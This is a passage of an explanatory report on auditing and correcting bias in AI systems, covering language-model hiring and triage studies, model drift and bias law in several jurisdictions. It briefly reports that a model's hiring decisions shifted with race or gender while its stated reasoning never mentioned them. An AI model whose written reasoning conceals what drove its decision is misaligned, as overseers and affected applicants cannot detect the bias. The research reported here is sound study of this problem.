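Results can vary a lot even without a correction. When one of Tomar's corrections narrowed a gap by race or sex, it made things worse for combined groups in 69.9% of cases, but rerunning the uncorrected model with different random choices produced the same pattern in 55.0% of cases. A fair comparison therefore needs an uncorrected version of the system running at the same time on similar people. Imana and colleagues had one for each of their ads, but Barcelona's employment agency had none.

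Missing demographic data can make a gap seem to close when the tool's results haven't changed. Suppose everyone in the first audit of the hiring tool stated their sex, and the tool advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. In the re-audit it advances the same numbers, but 20 of the women, including only 4 who advance, leave the question blank. The auditor now sees 36 of 80 women advance, or 45%, so the impact ratio appears to have risen from 0.8 to 0.9.

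Estimating people's groups when that information is missing can also mislead. Suppose a tool selects 50% of one group and 30% of another group of the same size. If an auditor guesses people's groups and is wrong about one in five people in each, the estimated rates will be 46% and 34%. The gap will appear to be 12 points when it is 20. An organisation that used applicants' own answers in the first audit and guesses in the second could report that it had cut the gap by 40% without changing the tool.

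Tomar found that missing data had less effect on which correction an auditor would recommend. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the whole audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. But Tomar hid the labels only while building the corrections and used the full set to measure the results, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could measure those results without the labels.

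Auditors can reduce the problem by collecting demographic information in the same way before and after the correction. If many people still don't answer, the auditor can recalculate both results under the same range of assumptions about those people. If the gap narrows under some plausible assumptions and widens under others, the auditor can't yet conclude whether the correction worked.

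## Biased outputs of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do thousands of different jobs, while the hiring tool in earlier examples does only one. People can also word each request in countless ways. This variety makes biased answers easy to find and hard to correct.

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time. It calculates which piece is likely to come next from the text so far, using billions of numbers called weights, which its developer sets during training. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to choose between two applicants, and a colleague discovers that swapping their names changes the choice. The recruiter can delete, report or overrule the answer, but none of this changes the weights. Telling the model that its answer was biased doesn't change them either, because it only adds text to that conversation. The next recruiter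 who asks a similar question therefore gets an answer from a model with the same tendency.

### Four places to intervene

| Intervention | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the output | Whether the user sees a given answer | The model, and any bias that a single answer doesn't reveal |
| Add an instruction | The text from which the model calculates its answer | The weights, so the effect depends on the rest of the text |
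| Retrain the model | The weights | Possibly, behaviour in situations unlike the training examples |
| Alter internal representations | The numbers the model calculates on the way to an answer | Biases that the edit didn't target |

Filters work best on slurs and explicit stereotypes, because these appear in the answer itself. A decision not to interview someone reads the same whether or not the person's name affected it. Finding out would require comparing it with the decision for an applicant who differs only in name, and a filter normally checks one answer at a time.

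A company that pays to use a model over the internet can add filters and instructions, but it needs access to the weights to change the model's internal representations. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release the weights of their main models.

### Biases that survived a correction

Researchers encountered this problem before modern chatbots existed. Older language software represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, and gave similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways. These vectors contained stereotypes. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs such as "he" and "she" to find a direction in the vectors that corresponded to gender, then subtracted it from other words so that "nurse" would be no closer to "she" than to "he".

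Gonen and Goldberg (2019) found that such corrections removed the bias along that direction but left words with similar stereotypes clustered together, as Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) explain in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* For example, "nurse" might still be close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser". Software using the corrected vectors could still learn which jobs people associate with women, even though the usual test no longer showed bias.

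Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found something similar in chatbots, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). The models' descriptions were comparatively positive when a prompt mentioned African Americans, but negative when the prompt only contained African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. The difference was especially large in newer models such as GPT-4, whose developers had used human feedback. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters can easily mark down an insult to a named group, but they are less likely to notice when a model describes someone negatively because of their grammar.

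Feedback during training may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites evidence that reward models, which automatically score answers during training, tend to score mainstream white English higher than African American English. African American English is also rare in the training text, appearing in as little as 0.007% of documents in one major dataset.

The prejudice against dialect has continued in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated text in African American English as less professional than text in standard American English, and its writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant in only 14. Sixteen models also gave lower ratings for intelligence. One could argue that the ratings for professionalism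 reflect how employers see the dialect, since "professional" partly describes a convention, but that doesn't excuse the ratings for intelligence.

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), ten models associated sentences in both African American English and a Nigerian vernacular with more negative words about housing than they did standard English sentences with the same meaning. They didn't consistently penalise a more prestigious Nigerian variety of English, which suggests that a dialect's social standing matters as well as its speakers' race or nationality.

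Language models can show more dialect bias when they compare texts directly, according to *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026). This matters for hiring, where a recruiter might ask a model to compare two cover letters. However, the study measured which stereotypes the models attached to each text, not whether real applicants missed out on jobs.

### Instructions and internal edits in hiring

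The easiest way to correct a model's bias is to add an instruction to the prompt, and in simple tests this works. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés with names that suggested a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the person. They tried four instructions against bias, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed description of fair hiring. With any of these in the prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

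Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, even though the instructions were still there. In one open model, Mistral Small, the gap between Black and white candidates grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. They suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description was responsible, but the gaps were about as large when they removed it.

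The results also depended on how the models answered. With Meta's description in the prompt, commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. When the prompt required reasoning first, the gaps disappeared. But they came back when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested one wording and found no bias could therefore introduce bias by adding a sentence unrelated to race.

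Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender for 63 résumés. The written reasoning never mentioned either, so a filter that searched for biased reasoning would have passed all of these decisions.

Karvonen and Marks then tried an internal edit on four open models. Each layer of a model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, its activations. The edit shifts these numbers in four steps:

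1. Run the model on short invented texts about people of different races, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which they differ, and rescale it to a length of one. Call this direction *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction. Call it *b*.
4. When the model processes a real résumé, move every activation *v* to the midpoint along *u*, leaving the rest of it unchanged: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

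For example, if the two groups average 2 and 6 along this direction, the midpoint is 4, so activations at 3 and 6 both move to 4. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender and applied both edits throughout the model.

The gaps that remained were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names but mentioned a link to a historically Black college, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This partly answers the objection to the corrected word vectors, because the edit reduced a bias that came from a different clue. But the researchers didn't test dialect, so an edit based on names might leave prejudice against dialect in place.

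Whether a remaining gap of up to 2.5 percentage points is small depends on what share of applicants the employer interviews. If a model recommends 50% of one group and 47.5% of another, the impact ratio is 0.95. If it recommends 10% and 7.5%, the ratio is 0.75, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

The edit also reduced some models' general ability. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small but by 3.7 for the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B. An employer that rents a commercial model can't make such an edit itself and would have to persuade the developer to make it.

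### Whether reducing one bias worsens others

A model uses the same weights to answer questions about gender, religion and everything else, so a change aimed at one bias can affect the rest. Chand and colleagues tried four corrections on ten models, all much smaller than today's leading ones. They aimed each correction at stereotypes about race, gender, religion or profession, then tested the model for all four.

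The test gives the model a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. The result combines two percentages. *C* is how often the model prefers at least one of the relevant continuations to the irrelevant one, and *S* is how often it prefers the stereotypical continuation to the one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal values are 100 for *C* and 50 for *S*.

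Score = *C* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*)/50

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of 160 experiments, while scores for other biases got significantly worse in 31.5% of 480 checks. Among the four corrections, editing the weights reduced the model's preference for the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of experiments, but adding an instruction did so in only 45%.

A model's score can fall even when its bias decreases. Suppose a model starts with *C* = 90 and *S* = 60, for a score of 72. A correction removes its preference for stereotypes but damages its language, leaving *C* = 70 and *S* = 50. The score falls to 70 even though the measured bias is gone. Some of the 31.5% may therefore reflect damaged language, although Chand and colleagues also found many cases where reducing one stereotype strengthened another. The religion test had only 78 examples, so a few changed answers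 could noticeably alter its result.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) retrained three small models to reduce gender bias. They used the BBQ benchmark, in which half of the questions leave out the information needed to answer. For example, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the correct answer to which teacher is good is that nobody can tell. In the other half, the text gives a reason to prefer one of the people.

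The researchers trained the models only on questions about gender, but overall accuracy improved for every other characteristic too, including race, age and religion. The average gain ranged from 3.7 to 14.5 points. However, all three models got worse at ambiguous questions about physical appearance, and one also got worse at those about disability and sexual orientation. These declines don't show in the overall scores because the models improved so much on questions that gave enough information to answer.

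This shows that the models were less likely to say they couldn't tell, which isn't quite the same as becoming more prejudiced. A model loses a point whether it wrongly picks the thinner person or the heavier one. Part of the improvement was also unrelated to fairness, since one model had often failed to answer in the required format before the training.

Neither study shows how often such side effects occur in leading chatbots. But in both studies, a developer who retested only the targeted bias would have missed the harm.

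### Teams of models that inherit a bias

Some developers now have several copies of a model discuss a problem before answering, hoping the copies will correct each other's mistakes. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether this also corrects bias in decisions about how urgently patients need care.

Wang and colleagues used 120 real emergency cases and made versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model first assessed the patient separately, then discussed the case for two rounds, and a final step combined their answers. The study tested five models in four arrangements, which differed in which copies could read each other's answers, for a total of 20 teams.

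All 20 teams, each made up of five copies of a language model, gave Black patients more urgent care than white patients with identical records. The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale, roughly equivalent to moving two to seven patients in every 100 up a level because of their race. Discussion narrowed the gap in seven teams, once by more than half, but left it unchanged or widened it in the other 13. If all five copies lean the same way, discussion is unlikely to correct the bias.

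More urgent care for one patient can make another wait longer, because an emergency department has limited staff. The patient's race was also not a medical reason for the difference.

The location of a correction mattered more than its wording. Deleting every mention of race before the final step barely changed the gap, because race had already influenced the copies' earlier assessments. Adding an instruction to be fair at the final step also had little effect, and telling every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 teams. But when none of the copies received the patient's race, the gap disappeared with almost no change in accuracy. The gap was certain to disappear in this experiment because the versions differed only in that label. In a real record, a proxy such as the patient's address could still reveal race.

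Wang and colleagues prefer a different correction, in which each copy gets a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no race stated. The gap between the copies with the Black and white versions shrank by 67% to 94% when every copy could read all the others' answers, but it grew in three of the five models when each copy could read only the previous one's. They suggest that their method could help with real records that contain proxies, but they didn't test this.

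The paper calls the problem "disparity laundering" because each part of the system can look fair when checked separately. The models were about equally accurate for Black and white patients, and an auditor who saw only one version of a patient would find the decision reasonable. But a paired test of a single model, which compares its decisions for versions of a patient that differ only in race, would have found the bias, because the copies had it before they started talking to each other. The paper therefore shows that checks of accuracy or individual answers can miss a bias, but not that models which pass a paired test can form a team that makes biased decisions.

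A single model showed no sex bias, but in one arrangement the discussion shifted towards ordering more scans for men. The shift had disappeared by the final decision, so it would not have changed any patient's care.

### How long an audit stays valid

A company that tests a rented model and adds an effective correction for bias can still lose that protection if the developer changes the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) measured how much a model's bias can change in a year. Facchini asked models from five providers whether to invest in a start-up, and how much. Within each comparison, the business description stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

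The largest effect was a preference for founders from Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua over those from less prestigious universities. All 16 runs on the main business description, including those on newer models, showed this preference and also favoured women. Facchini doesn't claim that the preference for elite universities is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic and might predict success. Its persistence shows that switching to a newer model may not remove a bias.

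The size of a bias is less stable. Of the four models tested in 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service a year later. Its average bonus for an elite university had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and a preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. A change this large across all nine effects that Facchini measured would occur by chance about once in 200 times. This evidence comes from only one model, and it is stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any individual change, since none of those passed the strictest test.

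Facchini can't tell what caused the change. The prompts were identical, and a repeat test five weeks later detected no change. OpenAI says it alters the infrastructure behind its models a few times a year, which can affect their answers, but no record links such an alteration to these results.

When a provider replaces a model, a bias can also move to a different part of the decision. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its newer model funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the average extra amount that those from elite universities received fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two-thirds.

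A model's outputs can change within a few weeks. The elite bonus from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from €36,700 in September 2026 to about €71,100 in October. That October, Google began sending requests for one version of Gemini to a newer version, while the old name continued to work. Google announced this in its online change log, but a customer who checked only the model's answers wouldn't have known.

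An employer in New York City can rely on a bias audit for up to a year, but none of the providers promises that much notice before withdrawing a model. OpenAI promises six months' notice for models like GPT-4.1 but gave only three. Facchini recommends recording which version produced each answer and repeating the audit whenever the provider changes the model. Since GPT-4.1's answers changed while its name stayed the same, a company would also need to run its own tests regularly.

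### What developers measure and report

Developers choose which of many possible biases to test for. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views making everyday choices. They searched 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic and found 506 scenarios in which the choices differed between groups. For instance, the simulated Native Americans and Pacific Islanders were less likely to use official forms and apps.

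The researchers were looking for such differences and could rewrite a scenario up to three times if it showed none, so 506 out of 804 isn't an estimate of how common the differences are. If each of the four attempts had a 5% chance of a false alarm, chance alone could explain at most about 150 of the cases. The experiment also tested how the model portrays people, which may differ from how it treats them.

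One problem with asking the public which of these biases to fix first is that people may accept stereotypes that match their expectations, as some did when 500 people compared the cases. In one scenario, simulated women were more likely than men to set off an alarm when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, but another thought it was realistic.

The companies' published tests are narrower. Anthropic divides the bias and integrity tests in one system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) into political even-handedness, the BBQ benchmark and election integrity. They don't include a paired test of job applications or a test of dialect.

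Companies most clearly connect measuring bias to changing the model in their work on political bias. Anthropic wants Claude to discuss opposing views with equal depth and quality, and it says in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it uses this standard to both train and test the model. Fox News reported that OpenAI had built an automated system to detect and reduce political bias, and that OpenAI found significantly less of it in GPT-5 than in earlier models. Both companies designed the tests for their own models. A model might do well on the kinds of questions its developer anticipated and still be biased on others, as happened when developers trained models not to insult named racial groups.

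For other kinds of bias, the link between detecting bias and correcting it is harder to see. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 performed about as well as its previous models on prompts about bias and integrity. The summary of those results describes no change made in response, possibly because the tests found little left to fix. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on its standard safety tests, which include bias.

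Finding no failures in a model's tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI added this caveat about its own tests when it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Karvonen and Marks found the same limit for bias by adding a company description to a hiring prompt.

Anthropic's June summary does describe a response to another problem. The new models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the instructions that its own website, claude.ai, gives the model before each conversation, and said it was working on the training of future models. A developer could respond to a biased result in the same way, with a quick instruction first and retraining later. But a company that had built a hiring tool on the same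 model wouldn't benefit until the retraining was finished, because instructions on claude.ai don't apply to other companies' software.

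## Laws and standards that require a response to a finding

Anthropic decided for itself how to respond to the problems its tests found in June 2026. Most organisations that find a bias have the same freedom, because few laws specify what they must do next. Texas's AI law requires nothing unless someone intended to discriminate. Colorado will require some disclosure, the UK requires public bodies to consider equality, and California lets courts weigh what an employer did about its test results. The European Union will require companies to correct or withdraw a biased system.

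| Demand after a finding | Law | Operative words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Texas's AI law | "a disparate impact is not sufficient by itself" to show intent | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclosure | Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Developers must describe "known limitations" and "known risks" | Starts January 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| Consideration | UK Equality Act 2010, section 149 | "have due regard to the need to" eliminate discrimination | In force since 2011 |
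| Evidence of a response | California's employment rules | "the response to the results" | In force since October 2025 |
| Correction | EU AI Act, Article 10 | "detect, prevent and mitigate possible biases" | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Correction or an end to use | EU AI Act, Article 20 | "to withdraw it, to disable it, or to recall it" | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Disclosure in Colorado

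In 2024, Colorado passed an AI law that would have required companies to act to avoid algorithmic discrimination, but the state repealed and replaced it before it took effect. A company using AI for decisions such as hiring or lending would have needed a written risk policy, an impact assessment and, in some cases, a yearly review. Industry attacked the law as too burdensome, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026.

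The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not require anyone to test for bias or correct it. If the developer of a hiring tool knew that it advanced fewer women than men, the developer would have to tell the employers that use it, since a known gap is presumably a known limitation. An employer would have to tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the tool's role. The applicant could correct wrong personal data, though not the tool's score, and ask for a human review if one is "commercially reasonable". But nobody would have to tell applicants about the gap or change the tool.

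Colorado's bill sets a demanding standard for human review. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision, must look at the original evidence and must not "default to the system output". In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people followed a biased model's recommendations even though they were free to ignore them. Colorado doesn't require anyone to check whether reviewers under the bill do better.

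Companies still have some reason to fix a biased tool, because the state's existing discrimination laws apply to decisions made with it. Courts will divide the fault between developer and employer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination. However, only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation first, which they can do by sending the missing notices without changing the tool. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the work in the first year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

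Enforcement of Colorado's replacement AI law may not start on time. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) scheduled a hearing for 26 October on draft rules. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the attorney general has agreed not to enforce the old law or its replacement until a court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

### Consideration in the UK

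Section 149 of the Equality Act, the public sector equality duty, requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a case brought by civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges, the Court of Appeal applied this duty to the force's use of live facial recognition. The court ruled against the force because officers had "never sought to satisfy themselves" that the software wasn't biased, though it didn't find that the software was biased.

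The force had two defences that other public bodies might try. It couldn't examine the training data because the manufacturer kept the details confidential, and its officers checked every match before acting. The judges replied that a public body can't hand its equality duty to a supplier, and that human checkers also make mistakes. After *Bridges*, a force that never tests its software for bias is taking a legal risk. The ICO now advises all forces to test routinely, and to look for bias in both the software and the choice of people for their watchlists.

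But the court also described the duty as one of process, not outcome. A public body can comply by testing a system, seriously considering the results and then keeping it anyway. When police chiefs lowered the threshold for national face searches in 2024, the duty required them to weigh the effect on women and Black people but left the choice of threshold to them.

The Equality Act separately prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that puts one group at a disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The prohibition could require a police force to correct its software, but someone would have to bring a claim, and most people don't know that police have searched their photos.

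### Evidence of a response in California

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, does not require employers to respond to the results of bias tests, but its rules make the response relevant in court. When someone sues over an automated hiring tool, a court can consider whether the employer tested the tool for bias. It can also consider the quality, scope and date of the tests, their results, and "the response to the results".

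Suppose three employers use a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 for women. The first never tested it. The second tested it and did nothing. The third tested it, stopped it from deducting points for career breaks, which were irrelevant, and tested it again. Not testing can count against the first employer, and not acting on the result can count against the second, while the third has evidence in its favour. All three could still be liable, because even a carefully tested tool can discriminate unlawfully.

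California's rule partly undercuts the advice of the lawyers who told Cathy O'Neil's clients not to look for bias, because employers there can no longer assume that ignorance is safe. A cautious lawyer might still think no test results look better in court than bad ones, and how often that is true will depend on how much weight judges give to each. Connecticut passed a similar rule in 2026 that lets courts treat testing as a mitigating factor, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

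### Correction and withdrawal in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to look for bias and mitigate it in "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Under Article 10, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must examine its data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, harm health and safety or damage fundamental rights, and take "appropriate measures" to prevent and mitigate them. It must also consider what its data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who did this properly might have noticed that the cost of a patient's care was a poor measure of how ill the patient was.

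Article 10 sets no maximum disparity, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about whether a measure was appropriate. It also concerns data, but some biases come from a threshold or from how staff use the results. Other articles fill part of this gap. Article 20 requires a provider with reason to think its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. Article 26 requires an organisation using a system to suspend it if the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

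None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

The delay also exempts some systems for longer. A system already on sale when the rules take effect will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This could discourage providers from reducing bias. If retraining a hiring tool to reduce a bias counts as a significant change, the provider would take on every other duty in the law, so it might make a smaller correction or leave the bias in place.

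The same amendments make it easier to collect the data needed to correct bias. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such information to find and correct bias, and a new Article 4a extends this permission to providers of other systems and organisations that use AI. Article 4a is already in force, but it "does not create any obligation" for these additional groups to look for bias or correct it.

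Two of Article 4a's conditions could complicate a re-audit. The organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, so it would need to confirm that the correction worked before deleting it. Any later check would require new data. The organisation also can't let other parties access the data, which could make it hard to use an outside auditor.

The EU's AI Office will have stronger powers over the systems it supervises directly. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, the office can order a company to comply within a set period and report what it did. For each day of delay, it can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

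### Standards for measuring and for treating bias

Technical standards also separate finding a bias from dealing with it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "measure", an organisation evaluates fairness and bias, then documents the results. Under "manage", it decides whether to go ahead with the system, ranks the risks and plans a response to the important ones. It should also be able to switch off a system that produces the wrong results.

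An organisation must do more than measure to follow the whole framework. But the framework is voluntary, and it allows an organisation to respond to a risk by accepting it. A company could document a racial gap, decide to accept it and still have followed the process. Accepting a gap is sometimes reasonable, for instance when it reflects a real job requirement, but the company makes that judgement itself.

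The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe how to assess bias in *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) and how to reduce it in a separate document, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024). Both documents offer methods but set no minimum result, so a company can adopt the first and ignore the second. A European standard on managing bias may be more binding, but the *Data and data governance guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, lists it as still in development. Regulators will presume that a company following an officially adopted standard complies with the parts of the AI Act the standard covers, so the details of the bias standard could matter more than the Act's phrase "appropriate measures".

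### The US federal retreat

Since 2025 the US federal government has been dismantling the enforcement that gave employers a reason to act on a disparity. In an executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, President Trump told agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact cases, which concern practices that disadvantage a group, intentionally or not. In September the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact by the end of the month. In December the Justice Department withdrew its rules barring organisations it funds, including many police forces, from practices with unintended discriminatory effects. The 2026 legal opinion against the four-fifths rule continued this policy.

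Trump argued in the order that disparate-impact law creates a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" whenever groups have different outcomes. He argued that employers then protect themselves by balancing their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination. There is some evidence for this worry, since New Haven threw out its firefighters' exam results because it feared a lawsuit over racial differences in the scores.

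Critics reply that an employer can overcome the presumption by showing that a test is related to the job and necessary to the business. They also argue that the law can't reach some unfair practices without this doctrine. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established it, a power company required a diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded many more Black than white workers, and the company hadn't shown that either one predicted who could do the work. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the workers without finding that the company meant to discriminate.

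The critics' argument is particularly strong for software. Nobody seems to have chosen health-care costs as a target in order to harm Black patients, so a law against intentional discrimination would probably not have applied. An audit that reveals the harm may not change this. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that a government discriminates intentionally only if it acts "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. If courts read a law like Texas's the same way, a company could learn that its tool disadvantages women, keep using it because it saves money, and not be liable.

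The federal government has also become suspicious of some corrections. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC is concerned that liability under Colorado's new law could push developers to alter their models' outputs, which might break the federal law against unfair or deceptive practices. The firm advises developers to be ready to show that they had a legitimate reason for any change and disclosed it. Chambers reports that the Justice Department went further in xAI's lawsuit, arguing that a requirement to mitigate algorithmic discrimination is unconstitutional.

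The FTC's position is reasonable when a developer secretly changes accurate predictions to make groups look equal. But many corrections make a system more accurate at its intended task. Training the health-care algorithm to predict illness, for instance, made it better at finding sick patients. Accuracy can also be misleading when the records are biased, as in the age discrimination data that Sariola and colleagues used.

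Employers still have reasons to test for bias. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so a president can't repeal it by order, and workers can sue without the EEOC's support. State laws still apply. But a lawsuit is less likely without a federal agency behind it, and an employer who adjusts results by race or sex now faces more risk from the government. Changing a rule for everyone remains the safest correction, but employers have less reason than before to look for biases that need a different kind of remedy.

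### Proposals for a duty to act

A legislature that wanted detected bias to be mitigated could start by setting a minimum impact ratio. A fixed number is easy to understand and enforce but also easy to game. Gerchick and colleagues describe a fear of "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors choose the data or the model that gives the best result.

Suppose a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women in the long run, a ratio of 0.75. An audit of 500 men and 500 women would still find a ratio of 0.8 or more by luck about 23% of the time. If the company can audit five separate groups of applicants and publish the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 73%. A regulator could prevent this by deciding in advance which applicants the audit must cover.

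A strict pass mark wouldn't stop a company from closing a gap by making outcomes worse for the better-off group. It would also rule out tests that exclude more women for good reason, such as a fitness test for firefighters. A threshold works better if falling below it requires a company to explain the gap or fix it, and meeting it doesn't give the company immunity.

A law could also require a correction plan with a deadline. Meta's settlement over housing advertisements suggests that deadlines work, since the company met its targets on time. It also shows that a company will deliver what the plan measures, which in that case was impressions, not reach. Upstart had no such obligation and rejected the fairer model its monitor recommended.

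Any correction plan or major change to a system needs a compulsory re-audit. Colorado's bill requires developers to tell their customers about updates likely to affect a tool's results, and that notice could trigger the re-audit. Re-audits would also need a regular schedule, because GPT-4.1's answers changed over a year while its name stayed the same.

The power to suspend a system is the strongest of these tools. In the Gujarat experiment, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones the regulator could most credibly threaten to close. Suspension can be too drastic, though, if the staff who take over from the system are just as biased. A regulator could often impose a temporary restriction instead, such as a higher threshold for police face searches. The regulator can do neither if it doesn't know about the bias, as the ICO didn't for over a year, so organisations would have to report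 their findings.

If an organisation must act only when it finds a bias, it can avoid the duty by not testing for one. The law therefore has to require testing as well, as the EU's will, or count a lack of testing against the organisation, as California's does.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to check that people challenging a decision that affects them can get the relevant information, dispute the data, reach a human responsible for the decision, and obtain a remedy in time. They also want affected communities to have a say in a system's objectives before anyone uses it.

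Appeals help individuals more than they help groups. If a tool wrongly rejects 100 women, 20 of them appeal and reviewers reverse half of those decisions, 10 women benefit and the tool continues to reject others. None of the 20 could tell from her own case that the tool treats women worse, but the organisation could if it were required to record every appeal and compare how often reviewers overturn the tool's decisions for women and for men.
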